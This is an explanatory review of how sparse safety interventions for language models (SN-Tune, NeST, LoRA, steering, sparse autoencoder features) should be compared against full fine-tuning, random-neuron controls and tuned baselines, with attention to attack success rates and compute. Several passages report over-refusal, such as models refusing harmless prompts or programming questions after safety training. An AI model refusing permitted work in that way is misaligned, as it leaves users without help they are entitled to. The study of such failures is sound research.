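# Baselines for Sparse Safety Interventions: What a Localized Method Must Beat to Count as Evidence

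## Sparse safety interventions and the claims made for them

A sparse safety intervention changes a language model's safety behavior, most often how readily it refuses harmful requests, by altering only a small part of the model's weights or activations. That part may be a few thousand neurons, a low-rank matrix added to the weights, one direction in the activations, or a set of weights that the method deletes. The usual alternative is full fine-tuning, which trains the model further and may change every weight. Full fine-tuning takes a lot of compute for a model with billions of weights, and when it works, it is hard to tell which of the many small changes mattered.

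Much of the interest in sparse safety interventions comes from reports that safety depends on a very small part of a model. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) copied the activations of about 5% of neurons from a safety-trained model into a version without that training, and recovered roughly 90% of the safety performance. In *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) put the share below 1% of all parameters. In *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, Li and Kim (2026) placed the "atomic functional unit for safety" at the level of the neuron. Some later work builds on this idea. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) explicitly assumes that a sparse subset of neurons can effectively influence safety behaviour.

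How much such results prove depends on their baselines. A baseline is the alternative method or condition that researchers compare an intervention with to learn what would have happened otherwise.

### Inside a transformer layer

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers usually some thousands long. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds two corrections to them. Attention brings in information from other tokens; a feed-forward network then works on each token separately. Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *NeST*, write this, with a normalization step left out, as

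h̃ = h + Attn(h)
h_next = h̃ + FFN(h̃)

The running vector h is the residual stream. It is one example of an activation, which means any value that the model computes while it processes a prompt. Activations change with every prompt. Weights do not: they are the numbers that training has fixed, and they sit in rectangular tables, the weight matrices, by which the model multiplies its activations. The feed-forward network of most current models has three of these:

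FFN(x) = [σ(x W_gate) ⊙ (x W_up)] W_down

Here W_gate and W_up each turn x into a longer vector, σ is a simple nonlinear function, ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, and W_down brings the result back to the original length.

The percentages of safety neurons reported by Chen and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues are shares of different things, because the two groups define "neuron" differently. Chen and colleagues note that the word can mean a single dimension of any activation, but they use it for the entries of the long vector in the middle of the feed-forward network. Each entry has its own column in W_gate and in W_up, which produce its value, and its own row in W_down, which carries the value onward. Zhao and colleagues count every row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron, in attention as well as in the feed-forward network. They located 77% of the safety neurons of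 one model, Llama2-7B-Chat, in attention, where Chen and colleagues did not look.

### Four families of intervention

Training under a mask is the closest relative of full fine-tuning. In ordinary training, a computer works out a gradient for each weight, the rate at which the error on the training examples rises as that weight rises, and moves the weight a small step the other way. A mask M, with ones at the selected weights and zeros elsewhere, blocks the step for all the others:

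W ← W − η (M ⊙ G)

where G holds the gradients and η sets the step size. SN-Tune, the method of Zhao and colleagues, first looks for neurons whose removal shifts a layer's output by more than a set threshold on every harmful query in a collection. It then trains only those, about 0.5% of the parameters, on 50 documents in which the model refuses harmful questions. NeST, the method of Behrouzi and colleagues, finds its neurons differently, with a simple classifier that tells harmful from harmless prompts by their activations. It groups neurons that respond alike and trains one shared correction per group, while every other weight stays as it was.

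LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, comes from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. It freezes a weight matrix W and trains a small addition to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W is a d × k matrix, B is d × r and A is r × k, with the rank r far smaller than d or k. An unrestricted update to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix would contain about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A at rank 8 contain 65,536 in total. After training, BA can be added into W, so the finished model runs no slower. The user chooses which matrices receive an addition, commonly the same kinds in every layer, and the training data determine the rest, so LoRA involves no search for the parts that matter.

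Steering leaves the weights alone and acts while the model runs. In the notation of *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026), it replaces an activation h by

h′ = h + αv

where v is a steering vector and α the strength. A common recipe for v, which *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) describes, is to average the activations over two contrasting groups of examples and subtract one average from the other. With harmful and harmless prompts as the two groups, the difference may serve as a direction for refusal. A researcher can also remove a direction: if v has length one, h − (h·v)v is what remains of h once its component along v is gone.

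Pruning, or ablation, sets selected units to zero:

W′ = (1 − M) ⊙ W

with M again marking the selected weights. Researchers often use it as a test on a model that is already safe, to see what breaks. Li and Kim removed 1.3% of the units of Llama-2-7B-Chat, those they had identified as critical to safety alone, and the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose from 10% to 66% on average. Its average accuracy on ordinary tasks slipped from 58.3% to 56.9%.

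Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features give researchers another way to choose what to steer or ablate. Single neurons are awkward targets because many of them respond to unrelated things; Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, mention one that could fire for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, by spreading each concept over many of them. An SAE is an auxiliary network that tries to undo the mixing. In the form that *LangFIR* (2026) uses, it computes

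f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU turns negative values into zero, and f is much longer than x. Training penalizes both the difference between x̂ and x and the total size of f, so only a few entries of f are active at a time. The SAE thus rebuilds the activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, each of which is a column of W_dec. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) steers the model by adding the average direction of several refusal features to the residual stream, and ablates the features by setting them to zero before rebuilding the activation.

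### How studies measure safety

The usual score is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test prompts to which the model gives an answer judged unsafe; lower is safer. The judge may be a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier or another language model. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, applied eight judges to the same 520 answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and got ASRs from 1.9% to 7.7%. A spread of that size could easily determine which of two methods scores better when their ASRs are 2% and 4%, though it could hardly account for a fall from 40% to 2%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many conclusions from ASR comparisons rest on figures that are not comparable.

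A model can also reach an ASR of zero by refusing everything, so studies need to measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests such as "How to kill a python process" (*Discern Truth from Falsehood*, 2026). Neither score can be inferred from the other. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, found almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance across 21 models. One of these, Airavata, refused 40.7% of harmless prompts while complying with 11.7% of harmful ones. Capability benchmarks, such as MMLU for broad knowledge and GSM8K for mathematical word problems, check whether the intervention has damaged the model's other abilities.

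### Effectiveness, efficiency and localization

Suppose a team selects 0.5% of a model's neurons using some test of their relevance to safety, trains only those neurons on harmful requests paired with refusals, and sees ASR fall from 40% to 2%. This example is invented, but published papers report figures in this range. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, reduced average ASR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 65.5% to 2.0%.

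So far the team has one baseline, the untouched model. It shows that ASR would have stayed at 40% without the intervention, which rules out the possibility that the model was already safe. But the team did several things at once. It chose training examples, trained for a certain time at a certain step size, restricted the training to a small set of neurons, and picked that set by a particular test. The 38-point fall is the combined result of these choices, and it could have come entirely from the training examples, even if the choice of neurons had no effect.

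The effectiveness claim is that the method improves safety at least as well as the available alternatives. For a developer, the alternative is usually ordinary training rather than doing nothing, so a drop in ASR from 40% to 2% is not enough to support the claim. The team should also run full fine-tuning on matched data, meaning the same examples in the same mixture, and measure ASR again. If full fine-tuning also reaches 2%, with similar over-refusal and benchmark scores, the sparse method has equalled the standard treatment. If full fine-tuning reaches 0.5%, the restriction has reduced the safety gain, and if it reaches only 10%, the restriction has apparently helped.

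To claim efficiency is to claim that the team saved compute, data, memory or effort, and the size of the saving depends heavily on what is measured. For the language model GPT-3, Hu and colleagues report that LoRA cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000, the memory needed for training by a factor of about three, and the training time by only about a quarter. Like the parameter count, "0.5% of neurons" measures how much of the model is trained. The invented team's model still has to process every training example with all of its weights, and searching for the right neurons takes further resources. A saving also means little unless the method matches the results of full fine-tuning, so supporting an efficiency claim requires comparing both the results of the two methods and the resources each used.

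The boldest claim is localization, that the method works *because* the chosen neurons are responsible for the behaviour. The baseline for this claim is a random control, which tests whether a different 0.5% would have worked as well. The team picks an equal number of neurons at random, trains them on the same data in the same way, and measures ASR. This control is needed because changing a small part of a model may work even if that part isn't special. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on a range of language tasks with a tiny fraction of the trainable parameters, and nobody had first looked for the parts of the model responsible for those tasks. In a model with eight billion parameters, 0.5% is still 40 million parameters, which may be enough to learn to refuse wherever they are in the model.

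Chen and colleagues ran a control of this kind for their own method. They copied over the activations of random neurons, matching the number of safety neurons in each layer, and found no effect on safety. This is good evidence against the idea that copying the activations of any 5% of neurons would work. Random neurons are harder to rule out when a method trains neurons, because training can adapt whichever ones it updates. If training random neurons brought the invented team's ASR down to 3%, the method would still be an efficient way to make the model safer, but the explanation would be wrong and the search for special neurons mostly wasted effort. If ASR stayed at 38%, the choice of neurons would clearly matter. The main tables of Zhao and colleagues compare SN-Tune with the untouched model and one rival method, but not with full fine-tuning or training of random neurons.

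Even a comparison with a strong baseline can mislead if the two methods are tested under different conditions. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) found in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* that an apparent advantage of SAE features over ordinary steering can disappear or reverse once the steering is properly matched.

*NeST* makes all three claims. Across ten text models, Behrouzi and colleagues lowered average ASR from 44.5% to 1.1%, while full fine-tuning on the same 20,000 examples lowered it to 1.0%. This supports the claim of effectiveness, at least as measured by ASR. They trained an average of 0.4 million parameters, compared with 7.6 billion for full fine-tuning, which supports the claim of efficiency by one of several measures. They also conclude that robust safety comes from concentrating the training on "localized, functionally coherent safety structures". The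 ASR figures and parameter counts don't establish this third claim, because they would be the same even if training a different set of neurons, grouped in the same way, also lowered ASR to about 1%.

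## Full fine-tuning on the same data

Full fine-tuning on matched data shows how much of a sparse method's improvement comes from the training examples and how much from restricting the training to a few weights. If A₀ is the ASR of the untouched model, the total improvement is a sum of two parts:

A₀ − A_sparse = (A₀ − A_full) + (A_full − A_sparse)

The first bracket is the effect of training on the examples when every weight can change. The second is the effect of restricting that training to the selected neurons, and it can be negative. For NeST, the average ASRs give 44.5 − 1.1 = (44.5 − 1.0) + (1.0 − 1.1), or 43.4 = 43.5 − 0.1, so the restriction made almost no difference to ASR. A study that leaves out full fine-tuning can report only the left-hand side, and its readers can easily credit the selected neurons with the whole drop in ASR.

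### What to keep equal and what to tune

Both methods need the same examples, including the same mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, and the same limit on epochs, or passes through the examples. A model trained only on refusals may start to refuse everything, and harmless questions with ordinary answers counteract this. If the sparse method gets both kinds of example and full fine-tuning gets only refusals, full fine-tuning will damage the model for reasons unrelated to how many weights it changes.

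Each method needs its own learning rate, the step size η in the update rule for masked training, because a value that barely trains the model under one method can ruin it under another. With Adam, the usual optimizer, each trained number moves by roughly η at each step, but the effect on the model depends on which other numbers move with it. Full fine-tuning moves every weight, while SN-Tune moves about one in 200. NeST shifts a whole group of neurons with each trained vector. In LoRA, the matrix B starts at zero, so early changes to A have almost no effect on the product BA.

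The best stopping point differs between methods too. Researchers can handle both problems by trying several learning rates for each method, saving the model at intervals, and choosing the best version on a validation set that shares no prompts with the test set. Their criterion has to include the model's other abilities, because the version with the lowest ASR may well be useless for other tasks. For example, they could choose the lowest ASR among versions that lose at most two points on MMLU.

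### SN-Tune

SN-Tune selects neurons whose removal matters on every harmful query. It measures the importance of a neuron N for a query x by the size of the change in the layer's output:

importance of N for x = ‖h₋N(x) − h(x)‖

where h(x) is the output of the layer and h₋N(x) is the output after setting the weights of neuron N to zero. Removing neurons one at a time would take far too long, so Zhao and colleagues calculate many removals in parallel, exactly in the feed-forward network and approximately in attention.

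The search doesn't require model answers, but it also doesn't use harmless queries, so it could select neurons that the model needs for any English sentence. It evidently does select some, because when Zhao and colleagues ran the same search on Wikipedia text and excluded the neurons that both searches found, too few safety neurons remained to protect a model fully against later training on mathematics.

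Training lasts only one epoch on the 50 refusal documents, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. The harmful score is the average ASR over plain harmful requests and three automated jailbreaks, programs that search for wording that gets past a model's refusals. Besides the gain on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SN-Tune lowered this score from 98.8 to 5.3 on the base version of Llama-2-7B, which had not been trained to follow instructions or refuse requests.

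The only rival method in the results tables is circuit breakers, which trains a model to break off when it starts to produce harmful output. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SN-Tune scored 2.0 and circuit breakers 3.0. On the Llama-2 base model, circuit breakers only got the score down to 90.5. But the obvious way to teach a base model to refuse is to train it on refusals, and SN-Tune does that whichever neurons it selects. The comparison shows that training selected neurons on 50 refusals worked better than circuit breakers, but the effect of training the whole model on the same 50 documents is unknown. Full fine-tuning might have matched SN-Tune's score of 5, or it might have damaged the model, and testing it would have taken only a short run.

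Zhao and colleagues report how SN-Tune performs under other training settings, which makes the missing baseline more interesting. On the Llama-2 base model, ten epochs reduced the harmful score to 0.0 but also reduced the average score on ability benchmarks from 29.8 to 0.0. Three epochs at a learning rate of 10⁻⁷ left an ability score of 6.8. Higher learning rates also reduced both scores to zero, and lower ones failed to teach the model to refuse. Only a single epoch at 10⁻⁶ produced a model that was both safe and usable, with an ability score of 31.6.

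The paper attributes the preserved ability mainly to the small number of neurons trained. But when the same number of neurons were trained for longer, the model lost all its abilities. Much of the preservation therefore seems to come from keeping the training short and gentle, which is also possible with full fine-tuning.

### NeST

Behrouzi and colleagues did run full fine-tuning, along with several rivals. To choose neurons, they feed the model equal numbers of harmful prompts and harmless reasoning questions, and record the highest value that each neuron in the feed-forward network reaches on each prompt. The classifier, a linear probe, uses these values to estimate the probability that a prompt is harmful:

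p(harmful) = sigmoid(w · a)

where a holds the recorded values and w the weight that the classifier gives to each neuron. Neurons whose weight is positive and lies well above the average for their layer become safety neurons. Unlike the search in SN-Tune, this one contrasts harmful prompts with harmless ones, although the harmless ones are all reasoning questions, so the probe may partly pick up a difference in subject or style.

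The correction that the neurons in a group share is a vector u, which NeST adds to the incoming weights of each of them:

w_i′ = w_i + u_group(i)

Half of the 20,000 training examples are adversarial harmful prompts from a collection called WildJailbreak, and the other half are reasoning questions. The test uses 1,000 other prompts from WildJailbreak.

| Method | Training data, as listed | Average ASR, ten models |
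|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | none | 44.5% |
| Full fine-tuning | 20,000 examples, 5 epochs | 1.0% |
| NeST | 20,000 examples, 5 epochs | 1.1% |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 20,000 examples, 5 epochs | 7.6% |
| SN-Tune | not listed | 50.4% |

SN-Tune did worse than no training at all. This result is hard to interpret because Behrouzi and colleagues' table of training data omits SN-Tune. If SN-Tune had its original 50 documents, its 49-point gap with NeST is partly due to NeST having 20,000 examples, and NeST also had the advantage of training on the same collection that supplied the test. If SN-Tune had all 20,000 examples for five epochs, it saw nearly 2,000 times as many as in its original setting, where ten passes through 50 documents had already done severe damage.

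The settings seem to have suited some models much better than others. On JailBreakV-28k, a second collection of jailbreak prompts, SN-Tune cut the ASR of Llama-3.2-1B from 23.1% to 1.1% but raised that of Qwen3-14B from 45.5% to 55.0%. The comparison shows that SN-Tune doesn't transfer easily to new models, but not that selecting neurons by its test is worse than selecting them with a probe.

Training on the same data can still be unfair to a method designed for a different kind of data. On JailBreakV-28k, circuit breakers trained on their original data lowered average ASR from 38.7% to 28.1%. When Behrouzi and colleagues added WildJailbreak prompts to the training set, circuit breakers instead raised ASR to 53.1%. The authors report both figures, which is the best policy here.

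The LoRA baseline matters more, because most developers would use LoRA if they wanted an alternative to full fine-tuning that takes less compute. It was trained on the same data as NeST and ended with about seven times NeST's ASR, though two features of the set-up may have worsened its result.

Behrouzi and colleagues ran LoRA at rank 1, the lowest possible, to keep its number of trainable parameters close to that of NeST. This tests which method does more with very few parameters, but it doesn't show how well LoRA can perform at higher ranks. NeST itself did better when it was less constrained. Its average ASR fell from 1.1% to 0.3% with a separate vector for each safety neuron instead of one per group, and to 0.5% with a looser threshold that admitted more neurons. LoRA might also have improved with a higher rank.

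NeST trained for five epochs "under the same optimization settings as Full FT and LoRA". If those settings include the learning rate, as the wording implies, at least one of the three methods probably used a learning rate that didn't suit it.

### Learning rates for LoRA

The most direct measurements come from Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). The researchers trained Llama and Qwen models with full fine-tuning and with LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512, trying a range of learning rates in every condition. When each method used its best learning rate, LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, as long as it was applied to all layers and had enough capacity for the data. LoRA's best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning. A fit to results from 14 models gave a factor of 9.8, and preliminary evidence put it nearer 15 for runs of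 fewer than about 100 steps. The researchers don't have an adequate explanation for the factor of ten.

In its *lora primer*, a guide for users, Thinking Machines warns that people often mistakenly keep the learning rate of full fine-tuning when they switch to LoRA. According to *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), LoRA's rate is usually 10 to 100 times higher. In that study's tests on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, LoRA averaged 55.2 at the lowest rate tested and 79.7 at 10⁻⁴. A rate that works for one LoRA run may also be wrong for another with a different rank. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) reports that the best rate stays roughly constant across ranks under some choices of initialization and scaling, while under others it is inversely proportional to rank.

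An untuned baseline can mislead a whole field. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) examined 64 studies of improved versions of LoRA and found that fewer than 30% had tuned the learning rate. One variant had reportedly beaten plain LoRA by 37.2% on commonsense reasoning, and another had reportedly beaten that variant by a further 40.0%. Lee and colleagues then tuned plain LoRA and nine variants separately, on four models with 0.6 to 13 billion parameters, and the best results of all ten methods were within 1–2% of each other. The methods differed mainly in their best learning rate, in one case by a factor of ten, so a test at a single rate had favored whichever method that rate suited.

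Lee and colleagues offer a partial explanation from classical learning theory. The best learning rate should vary inversely with the steepest curvature of the error surface around the starting point:

η_best ∝ 1 / λ_max

where λ_max, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives, measures that curvature. Three of the variants begin training from a point where λ_max is much larger than it is for plain LoRA, and these variants did need lower rates. Masked neurons and shared vectors also change which directions training can move in, so there is little reason to expect that a sparse safety method will share its best rate with LoRA or with full fine-tuning.

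The shared settings may have handicapped the LoRA baseline in the NeST comparison. They evidently suited full fine-tuning, which reached 1.0%, but a learning rate that suits full fine-tuning would be about ten times too low for LoRA. This could well account for some of the difference between LoRA's 7.6% and NeST's 1.1%. We can't estimate the size of the effect on ASR from these studies, because they measured training loss or scores on general tasks. NeST did well under the same settings, and a method that works without much tuning has practical merit, but that is a weaker claim than outperforming LoRA.

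An earlier version of the paper adds to the doubt. In it, Behrouzi and colleagues reported an average of 4.4% for NeST, and the same averages for full fine-tuning and LoRA as in the later version. NeST therefore improved by more than three points between versions, while LoRA, its closest lightweight rival, did not improve. A sweep over learning rates and ranks for LoRA would resolve the doubt.

### LoRA and full fine-tuning in safety training

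Two studies from 2025 compare LoRA with full fine-tuning for safety, and both favor LoRA. They show that the outcome of this comparison depends strongly on the data mixture and the learning rate.

In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained instruction-tuned models on about 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe answers. They ran full fine-tuning twice, once on the safety data alone and once with 12,000 general examples mixed in, but they ran LoRA only on the safety data.

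| Model | Training | ASR on WildJailbreak | MMLU | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | untouched | 40.05% | 70.4 | 71.2 |
| | full, safety data only | 0.05% | 67.2 | 60.4 |
| | full, safety and general data | 16.25% | 68.8 | 61.4 |
| | LoRA, safety data only | 7.80% | 69.5 | 70.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | untouched | 18.30% | 54.5 | 45.8 |
| | full, safety data only | 0.05% | 9.3 | 32.6 |
| | full, safety and general data | 15.30% | 63.4 | 42.0 |
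| | LoRA, safety data only | 0.45% | 53.5 | 45.6 |

On identical data, full fine-tuning has the lowest ASR for both models. Training on safety data alone lowers Llama's MMLU score from 54.5 to 9.3. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would give about 25, and a score of 9.3 means that the model mostly failed to answer in the required form. Mou and colleagues read the outputs of such models and found frequent refusals of harmless requests. Adding the general examples brought the score up to 63.4, higher than that of the untouched model. The run on safety data alone is therefore not good evidence that changing all the weights destroys a model's knowledge, because most of the loss on MMLU came from training the model on nothing but refusals.

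Adding the general examples raised ASR on WildJailbreak from almost zero to about 15% for both models. Qwen still lost about ten points on MATH-500, a test of competition mathematics, as it had without them. In further runs, Mou and colleagues varied the amount of general data between 4,000 and 20,000 examples and found that more of it preserved more ability but lost more of the safety gain. The choice of dataset also mattered. Full fine-tuning is therefore a range of possible baselines with different trade-offs, and a study that reports a single mixture covers only one of them.

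This objection doesn't explain all of LoRA's advantage. On Llama, LoRA reached an ASR of 0.45% without losing mathematical ability, and neither run of full fine-tuning came close to doing both. Mou and colleagues also gave the two methods different learning rates, 10⁻⁶ for full fine-tuning and 10⁻⁵ for LoRA, because higher rates made the fully fine-tuned model forget and lower ones made LoRA slow to converge. Thinking Machines found the same tenfold difference. The comparison still lacks a run of LoRA on the mixed data, and it reports full fine-tuning only at the end of three epochs. ASR was 0.05% by then, so stopping earlier might have preserved more of the model's ability with little loss of safety.

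*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (Xue and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Safety training often makes such models worse at reasoning, an effect known as the "safety tax". Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained three models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on harmful requests paired with short refusals, and tested them after every epoch on harmful questions, mathematics, science and programming. Both methods made the models much safer, but full fine-tuning reduced reasoning accuracy, while LoRA left it close to the original level. LoRA needed only rank 1 to do this, which counts against the idea that rank alone held it back in the NeST comparison. However, the training data taught only one simple response, whereas half of the NeST data consisted of reasoning questions, which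 may need more capacity.

Full fine-tuning was probably the method with the wrong settings in this study. Both methods used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is 50 times the rate Mou and colleagues chose for full fine-tuning after seeing higher rates cause forgetting. Testing after every epoch partly makes up for this by allowing early stopping, but none of the five epochs at too high a rate gives the result of training at a lower one. The training data also contained no harmless examples. Xue and Mirzasoleiman mention that the fully fine-tuned model often refused programming questions, so some of its lost accuracy, like Llama's lost MMLU points, was over-refusal.

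They explain the advantage of LoRA with a simplified mathematical model in which each task is a linear map. The inputs of a task carry a signal in that task's own directions and faint noise in all the others. For a weight matrix W, the error on a task with target Θ is

L(W) = s²‖P(W − Θ)‖² + σ²‖P⊥W‖²

where P keeps the task's own directions, P⊥ keeps the rest, and s and σ are the strengths of the signal and the noise. The second term does the damage. In safety data, the directions that reasoning relies on contain nothing but noise, and the best response to noise is to set the weights there to zero. Full fine-tuning, run to the end, does so and erases the ability. A low-rank update can't change that many directions at once, so most of the ability survives.

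The proof assumes training on safety data alone until convergence. If the same model is trained on a mixture of both tasks, full fine-tuning can reach W = Θ_reasoning + Θ_safety, which has almost no error on either task because each part adds only a little noise to the other. The forgetting in this model therefore comes from training on safety data alone, and either limiting the rank or mixing in reasoning data can prevent it.

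The advantage of LoRA also disappeared when Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested an instruction-tuned model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct. They suggest that following instructions takes up fewer directions than reasoning, so a low-rank update disturbs more of it. But Mou and colleagues found a clear advantage for LoRA on instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The two studies differ in model size, benchmarks and learning rates, any of which could explain the disagreement. The evidence so far supports LoRA as a good way to add refusals to a capable model when only safety data are available, but not the broader claim that full fine-tuning necessarily reduces a model's abilities.

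### When full fine-tuning is still a poor choice

A developer may have good reasons to avoid full fine-tuning even when it gives the lowest ASR. Reducing ASR from 1.1% to 1.0% is worth little if it takes far more memory, and reducing it from 7.8% to 0.05% may not justify losing ten points in mathematics. Mixing in general data helps, but finding a suitable dataset and proportion takes repeated training runs, and the best mixture for one model may not suit another. LoRA also leaves the original weights untouched, so a developer can remove or replace a safety update without retraining, and one server can hold many versions of a model.

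These advantages grow when safety training must be repeated as new jailbreaks appear. Mou and colleagues simulated this by dividing 15 types of jailbreak into three groups and training on each group in turn. After the third round, Llama-3.1-8B trained with LoRA had an ASR of 1.5% on WildJailbreak and an MMLU score of 53.7, compared with 8.65% and 44.7 after full fine-tuning. Part of LoRA's lead probably comes from its training objective, however. LoRA trained on safe answers alone, while full fine-tuning used direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of safe and unsafe answers. In their single-round experiments, direct preference optimization had lowered ASR less than training on safe answers did, whichever weights were trained.

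## Compute, parameter counts and tuning effort

Lower resource use is the main reason to prefer a sparse method that only matches full fine-tuning on ASR. Papers usually report this as the number of trainable parameters, which is a poor guide to how much computation training takes.

### Counting operations

When a token passes through a weight matrix, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. For a model with N weights and a training set of D tokens, the forward pass, which produces the model's predictions, therefore takes about 2ND operations. The backward pass then works from the last layer to the first and calculates two sets of gradients at each matrix. The layers below need the gradients for the activations before they can calculate their own, and the optimizer needs the gradients for the weights. Each set takes another 2ND operations, so full fine-tuning costs

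2ND + 2ND + 2ND = 6ND

Thinking Machines derives the same three equal parts for a single matrix, and *Neural Thickets* (2026) uses the same totals to compare the compute that several training methods need. The estimate leaves out the operations attention uses to compare tokens, which can add a lot of compute when texts are long.

A method that trains only a fraction f of the weights can skip the weight gradients for all the others. It still needs the whole forward pass, and it needs activation gradients all the way down to the lowest layer that contains a trained weight. If that layer is near the bottom, the cost is

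2ND + 2ND + 2fND = (4 + 2f)ND

However small the trained fraction f is, the method uses at least two-thirds as much compute per token as full fine-tuning. Behrouzi and colleagues report in their results that NeST trained about 17,700 times fewer parameters than full fine-tuning, while their introduction gives the factor as more than 5,800. The discrepancy doesn't matter for compute, because 6/(4 + 2f) comes to 1.50 with either figure. Full fine-tuning therefore needs at most about 1.5 times as much compute per token as NeST.

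LoRA has almost the same limit. For a d × d matrix and rank r, Thinking Machines counts 2d² + 6dr multiply-adds per token, compared with 3d² for full fine-tuning. At d = 4,096 and r = 8, LoRA needs 67.1% as many multiply-adds as full fine-tuning.

Compute can fall further when all the trained weights are in the upper layers, because the backward pass can stop early. Training a few weights in the last quarter of a model would take about 2.5ND of compute, 2.4 times less than full fine-tuning. *Parameter Efficient Fine-Tuning of Segment Anything Model for Biomedical Imaging* (2025) found a similar pattern in an image model, where training fewer parameters did not clearly reduce memory or time per step unless the whole encoder, which processes the image first, was frozen. NeST and SN-Tune can't benefit much from this. NeST looks for safety neurons in every layer, and Zhao and colleagues found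 that disabling the safety neurons in the first 10 layers of Llama2-7B-Chat was enough to break its safety almost completely.

SN-Tune may save less than a third, because a program that calculates all the gradients and then masks most of them still performs 6ND operations. *Adaptation Circuits for Compute-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Kialy and Ben-Artzi, 2026) measured this effect on an 86-million-parameter vision transformer. Five of the seven methods it profiled are shown here, with their compute relative to full fine-tuning.

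| Method | What it trains | Share of weights | Operations per epoch | Time per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | everything | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CFT | selected attention heads and feed-forward blocks | 17% | 81% | 77% |
| SPT | weights selected by their gradients | 1.2% | 76% | 106% |
| LoRA | added low-rank matrices | 0.4% | 68% | 74% |
| GPS | weights selected by their gradients | 0.3% | 100% | 101% |

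GPS calculates every gradient before applying its mask, so training 0.3% of the weights takes as much computation as training all of them. SPT performs about a quarter fewer operations than full fine-tuning but takes slightly longer. *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think* (2025) reports that LoRA can also take longer than full fine-tuning on some set-ups, because its added matrices create overhead that the savings outweigh only in very large models. A comparison therefore needs both operation counts and measured times, since times also depend on the hardware and the program.

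### Memory and storage

Training few parameters saves a lot of memory. For each trained weight, training with the Adam optimizer stores a gradient and two running averages. At four bytes each, these take about 91 GB for the 7.6 billion parameters that full fine-tuning trained on average in the NeST study, and about 5 MB for NeST's 0.4 million. Both methods also need memory for the model itself, about 15 GB at two bytes per weight, and for the activations that the backward pass uses. According to Thinking Machines, full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many processors as running the same model, while LoRA needs only slightly more than running it.

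NeST's corrections would fit in less than 1 MB, whereas each fully fine-tuned version of the model takes another 15 GB.

Searching for the right units can cancel the memory savings. Kialy and Ben-Artzi's method, CFT, peaked at 24.8 GB, compared with 21.7 GB for full fine-tuning, because its search stores activations that training doesn't need.

### Parameter counts and training times

Zhao and colleagues list SN-Tune with 0 parameters and circuit breakers with 27.5 to 34.1 million because they count only the parameters that a method adds to the model. Behrouzi and colleagues count the parameters that a method trains, and their average for SN-Tune is about 116 million across ten models. One model, Phi-4-mini, raises this average considerably. They trained 599 million parameters in it, or 16% of the model, compared with an average of 62 million in the other nine.

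Another way to compare methods is to count the weights they change. NeST trains 0.4 million parameters but changes more weights than that, because the neurons in a group share a correction. When Behrouzi and colleagues gave each safety neuron its own correction, the number of trained parameters rose to 5.3 million, so ordinary NeST changes roughly that many weights. LoRA generally changes every entry of every matrix it is applied to, so it isn't sparse by this count.

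Even at rank 1, LoRA had over nine times as many trained parameters as NeST on average. Its count rose from 0.5 million on Qwen2.5-7B to 18.8 million on Qwen2.5-14B. Doubling a model's size can't increase the count that much if LoRA uses the same rank and adapts the same kinds of matrix, so either the settings differed between models or some of the counts are wrong.

Training times are also hard to compare when methods use different amounts of data. SN-Tune took 2 minutes on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and 4 minutes on one with 13 billion, while circuit breakers took between 21 and 43 minutes. But SN-Tune trained on 50 documents, while circuit breakers used about 4,000 safety documents and a similar number of ordinary ones. That gap in data is large enough to explain the whole difference in time.

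A rough calculation supports this. If each of the 50 documents has 500 tokens, full fine-tuning of a model with 8 billion parameters takes 6 × 8 × 10⁹ × 25,000 = 1.2 × 10¹⁵ operations, which a modern data-center processor can finish in well under a minute. Training only the safety neurons could save at most a third of that. Much of SN-Tune's two minutes probably went to something else, such as loading the model. Needing only 50 documents is still a real saving in data.

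### The cost of finding the units

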